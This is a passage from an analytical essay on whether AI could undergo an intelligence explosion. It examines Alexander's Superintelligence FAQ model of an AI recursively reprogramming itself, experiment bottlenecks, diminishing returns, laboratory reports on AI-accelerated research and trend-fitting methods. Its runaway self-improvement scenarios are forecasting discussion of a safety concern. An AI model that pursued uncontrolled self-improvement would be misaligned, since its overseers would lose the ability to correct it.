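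The dog example is a bigger problem for the copying argument, because a million dogs can't play chess either. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. The game suggests that numbers can be a poor substitute for ability, although voting is a crude way to combine people's ideas, and a company that divides up a job does much better. How much copying helps therefore depends on where in the human range AI stalls. A million copies of a great mathematician might quickly prove the Riemann hypothesis, which a million copies of a mediocre one might never prove.

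Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. A crowd of weak chess players can outvote its own errors because each player goes wrong in a different place, but a hundred copies of one player may go wrong together. Suppose each copy estimates some quantity with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of n copies then has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

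which never falls below ρσ², however many copies there are. If ρ is 0.5, a million copies only halve the variance. This matters most when all the copies work on the same question. It matters less when they divide up a job and each reads a different paper or tests a different part of a program. Developers can also train copies into different specialists, one of the arrangements Genewein and colleagues consider, though specialists that began as the same model may keep some of its blind spots.

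### Waiting for experiments

A more serious limit on both speed and copying is that research involves more than thinking. Suppose a scientist spends a fifth of the year, or 73 days, waiting for cells to grow or instruments to collect data, and the other 292 days thinking. If she thinks two hundred times faster, the 292 days shrink to a day and a half, but the 73 days stay the same. She finishes a year's work in about 74.5 days, so her output rises less than fivefold. In general, if a fraction f of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes k times faster, output rises by a factor of

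S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

With f = 0.2 and k = 200, S is 4.9, and even infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to 5. Under these assumptions, Alexander's Einstein makes a breakthrough on TaihuLight about once a year instead of every nine days. Alexander says that one Einstein at normal speed was enough to lay the theoretical foundation for nuclear weapons. But Einstein published the equivalence of mass and energy in 1905, and it was only in 1938 that chemists discovered nuclear fission by experiment.

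The fraction f can change, though, because scientists who can do much more thinking can plan better experiments, replace some with simulations and run others side by side. If better planning removed half the waiting in the example, output would rise almost tenfold. The fraction also varies greatly between fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research is limited by the compute needed to test new models. Even a fivefold gain is well above the human pace, so slow experiments are a reason to expect slower progress rather than a halt at human level.

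Checking work is much quicker in software than in a laboratory. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he rewrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in the Rust programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. Little of the work had to wait for anything outside the computer, because new code can be run within minutes and the old version of Bun already defined what the new one should do. Genewein and colleagues list this rewrite among the jobs that almost anyone could order for a few dollars if the cost of running AI keeps falling.

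## AI that improves AI

AI research is mostly done in software, so it might speed up more than research that needs a laboratory. Alexander calls this a "very concerning reason" to expect a fast takeoff. In question 2.1.2 of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, he imagines an AI as able as Einstein that studies AI instead of physics. After each discovery it reprograms itself to be more intelligent, so it makes the next discovery sooner. He compares this to a critical mass. Advances in AI bring only modest benefits until the AI reaches some level of ability, after which a tiny improvement starts a loop that runs until it meets a physical limit.

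### Forty breakthroughs a year

Alexander's example begins on 1 January with an AI that makes forty breakthroughs a year, or one every 9.1 days. Each breakthrough makes the AI about 10% faster. He dates the first three to 10, 18 and 25 January, which fits a rule that each wait is 0.9 times as long as the one before: 9.1 days, then 8.2, then 7.4. These waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

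9.125 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9.125 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 91 days

The AI has therefore made infinitely many breakthroughs by about the start of April. Each wait is a tenth of the time left before that date, so when the AI reaches one breakthrough a second, after about 129 breakthroughs, ten seconds remain. Alexander says the AI reaches that speed on 29 March, which is a few days too early.

Alexander calls this growth exponential, but it is hyperbolic, which is faster. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as 2ᵗ, gets very large but is still finite on any given date. Walsh contrasts it with 1/(1 − t), which grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at t = 1.

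The example also assumes that the hundredth breakthrough takes no more work than the first. If each one instead takes 15% more work than the last, each wait is 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. The AI makes 25 breakthroughs in the first year, 13 in the second and 9 in the third.

In general, if each breakthrough makes the AI g times faster and the next breakthrough d times harder, the waits change by a factor of d/g. The loop runs away if d is smaller than g and fades if d is larger. In Alexander's example g is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the loop can tolerate breakthroughs that get up to 11% harder each time:

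| Each breakthrough is harder by | Each wait, compared with the last | Breakthroughs in the first year | AI's speed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the FAQ) | 0.90 | endless, by early April | no limit |
| 11% | 1.00 | 40 | 68 times |
| 15% | 1.035 | 25 | 14 times |
| 30% | 1.17 | 13 | 4 times |

Only the second row is exponential. The FAQ assumes the most favourable row without arguing for it, and a small change in difficulty would remove the explosion.

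A fading loop is still very different from a plateau. In the 15% case, the AI makes 78 breakthroughs in ten years and ends up about 3,700 times as fast as it began. If it started at Einstein's level, it would far surpass any human thinker long before the loop became too slow to matter. For AI to stay near human level, breakthroughs would have to bring smaller and smaller gains as well as get harder to find.

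### Diminishing returns

Walsh considers the possibility that each generation of AI improves by only half as much as the last. If the first gain is 50%, AI can go on improving forever and never more than double its intelligence. If the first gain is 10%, as in the FAQ, the total gain approaches 20%, and an AI that started at Einstein's level would stay close to it.

The halving is an illustration, though, and Walsh offers no measurements to support it. His evidence is that AI systems had usually made easy gains at first and then run into great difficulties. He also quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who together with Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows science because researchers need more and more specialised knowledge as they go deeper.

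More recent figures do not show gains shrinking like this. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year for a decade, mostly through many small changes. But the field's workforce and funding also grew to unprecedented levels over that time. If steady progress needed ever more people and chips, the problems were getting harder and the extra effort was making up for it.

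In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding takes an example of a feedback loop that fades from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel used its own chips to design better ones, but Naam wrote in 2010 that the company's growth was slowing, as it does at most technology companies that reach a reasonable size.

The comparison with Intel has a weakness, because faster chips took over part of the design work but didn't make the engineers think faster or increase their number. An AI that could replace the engineers would remove that limit. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on this difference when they argue that the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold each year. If research effort grew that fast, problems would have to get 25 times harder every year to hold progress to a constant pace.

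Vinding replies that a million times as many programmers would soon run short of something else, such as chips or energy. This is a good objection to a lasting runaway, because an AI that can rewrite its own code in an afternoon still can't build a chip factory that quickly. It is less persuasive about the first few years, when better algorithms could still get more out of existing chips. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to eventually bend the growth curve into an S shape, but say nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

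### Running short of experiments

AI researchers need computing power both to think and to train models, which they must do to find out whether an idea works. Suppose that a fifth of the first wait in Alexander's example, or 1.8 days, is spent on experiments that greater intelligence can't shorten. The waits then shrink towards 1.8 days instead of zero, so the AI never makes more than about 200 breakthroughs a year and there is no explosion in April.

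The loop could also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a laboratory can repeat last year's experiments with a third of the computing power. But Genewein and colleagues also report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If an idea has to be tested at nearly the full size of the newest models, the computing power needed for tests will grow about as fast as that used for training. So any saving in computing power depends heavily on whether results from small models hold for large ones.

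Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. However, they worked on a small version of the problem, where experiments are cheap, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, where the problem remains unsolved.

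### What the laboratories report

Google says AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the results (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code*). But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved.

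These facts are compatible. If writing code is half of a research project and AI speeds up that half eightfold, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. If the project then has to wait for computing time, the gain is smaller still. A loop like the FAQ's requires AI to speed up all the slow steps, not only coding.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In this article the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than an AI that redesigns itself. Both statements could be true if AI's help had become necessary to maintain the usual pace. The setting may also matter, since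 a company has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up in an interview. The safety report is the better evidence because it directly addresses the speed of the whole research process.

Anthropic reports larger effects. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves. Even a real fourfold gain in each person's output would not make AI progress four times as fast if the computing power for experiments stayed the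 same.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

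Tests of specific research skills show more clearly which steps AI has taken over. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Walsh objected in 2016 that being good at a task is different from being able to improve the way you learn it, and that all improvements to learning algorithms had come from people. Results like these weaken his objection, at least where the goal is clear and a computer can measure success.

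His objection still has force when the task is to invent a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The human technique has an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The result is early and covers only one technique, but the experiment tested the kind of discovery Alexander's Einstein was supposed to make every nine days.

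Anthropic doubts that such discoveries matter as much as the FAQ implies. It argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. The company also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. But because Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, and another copy of Claude did the judging, we can't tell from this test whether Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers overall.

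### Following a trend off a cliff

In question 2.1.2.1 the FAQ's imaginary reader asks whether all this just follows an exponential trend "off a cliff". Alexander admits the risk but gives two examples of trends that lasted longer than seemed possible. The first is world output, which by his figures took a thousand years from AD 1 to double, then five hundred to double again, then three hundred. He says it now doubles about every ten years, which would have seemed absurd in 1800.

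This trend did not continue as he suggests. If every doubling had taken half as long as the one before, all the doublings would have fit into two thousand years, and output would have become infinite around the year 2000. Instead, growth settled at roughly 3% a year after inflation, which doubles output in about 23 years. Because output kept growing after the acceleration ended, the example supports neither runaway growth nor a plateau.

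His other example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Alexander starts with 500 transistors in 1965, doubles them every eighteen months and says that this gives the correct figure of ten billion for 2015. In fact that rate gives more than five trillion, over five hundred times too many. His numbers fit a doubling every two years, the rate Walsh reports. Moore's law shows that exponential growth can last for half a century, but also that a small error in the rate can make a forecast badly wrong even when the trend continues.

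Alexander returned to the subject in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. He accepts that all exponential growth must flatten eventually, as the airspeed record did at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. But he complains that forecasters keep predicting it will flatten right away. Official forecasters predicted this for solar power year after year, while it kept growing at the same rate.

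First place in what he calls the "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" goes to a paper from the Wharton business school. METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need, and had found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models:

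h(d) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here h is the task length for a model released on date d, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it bends. They found that the curve had begun to bend on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid of this kind is at half its final height when it begins to bend, so their curve implied that AI would never manage tasks more than twice as long as it could in June 2025. Anthropic says Claude could do tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025 and of 12 hours a year later, which is above that ceiling.

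Alexander is a little unfair to the paper. Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were. They also offered a more interesting model, in which AI's ability is the product of two sigmoids, one for basic language models and one for the later technique of training models to reason step by step. As progress from one technology flattens, the next takes over, so overall ability can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. In the model, the reasoning curve bends in June 2026 and a plateau follows soon afterwards. That fits poorly with METR's findings in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. If the tests become too easy for the models, a measured curve could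 flatten even while the models keep improving.

For people who don't trust any detailed model, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's law: a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which gives it another seven years, and a 22% chance of lasting less than two. The second number comes from a Pareto distribution, in which a trend that has lasted t years ends within the next s years with probability

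P = 1 − (t / (t + s))ᵅ

With t = 7, s = 2 and α = 1, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Alexander says that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but with α = 1 seven years is the median and the average is infinite. Setting α = 2 makes the average seven years and raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%.

The starting date matters just as much. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed, and Epoch AI finds that progress on its index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024. By that count, the trend was about two years old when he wrote, and even with α = 1 it had a 50% chance of changing within another two years. But the last change was an acceleration, and the rule doesn't predict whether the next will be a speedup or a slowdown. The rule is a useful answer to someone who insists that progress must start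 to flatten now, but it is weak evidence that progress won't.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the shape of the curve more directly. It fits eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compares how well each predicts later ones. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the general index, METR's task lengths and a set of mathematics tests. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed none. The three that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

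The best of the three descriptions was a pair of straight lines, with a jump and a slope two to three times steeper once models began to reason step by step. Epoch AI likewise finds that its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. The self-improving loop the FAQ describes should make the line keep getting steeper, but this looks more like one new technique that raised the speed once. The evidence isn't decisive, because several steadily accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. The result also depends on the scale, as Walsh pointed out about intelligence in general, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

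Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls. More data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and getting past that point might take a new idea as important as the transformer, the design behind all current leading models. Shortages of chips or electricity could also hold AI back. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far. Even a chip shortage would stop AI at whatever level it had reached by then, and in mathematics AI is already beyond what people had managed on their own.
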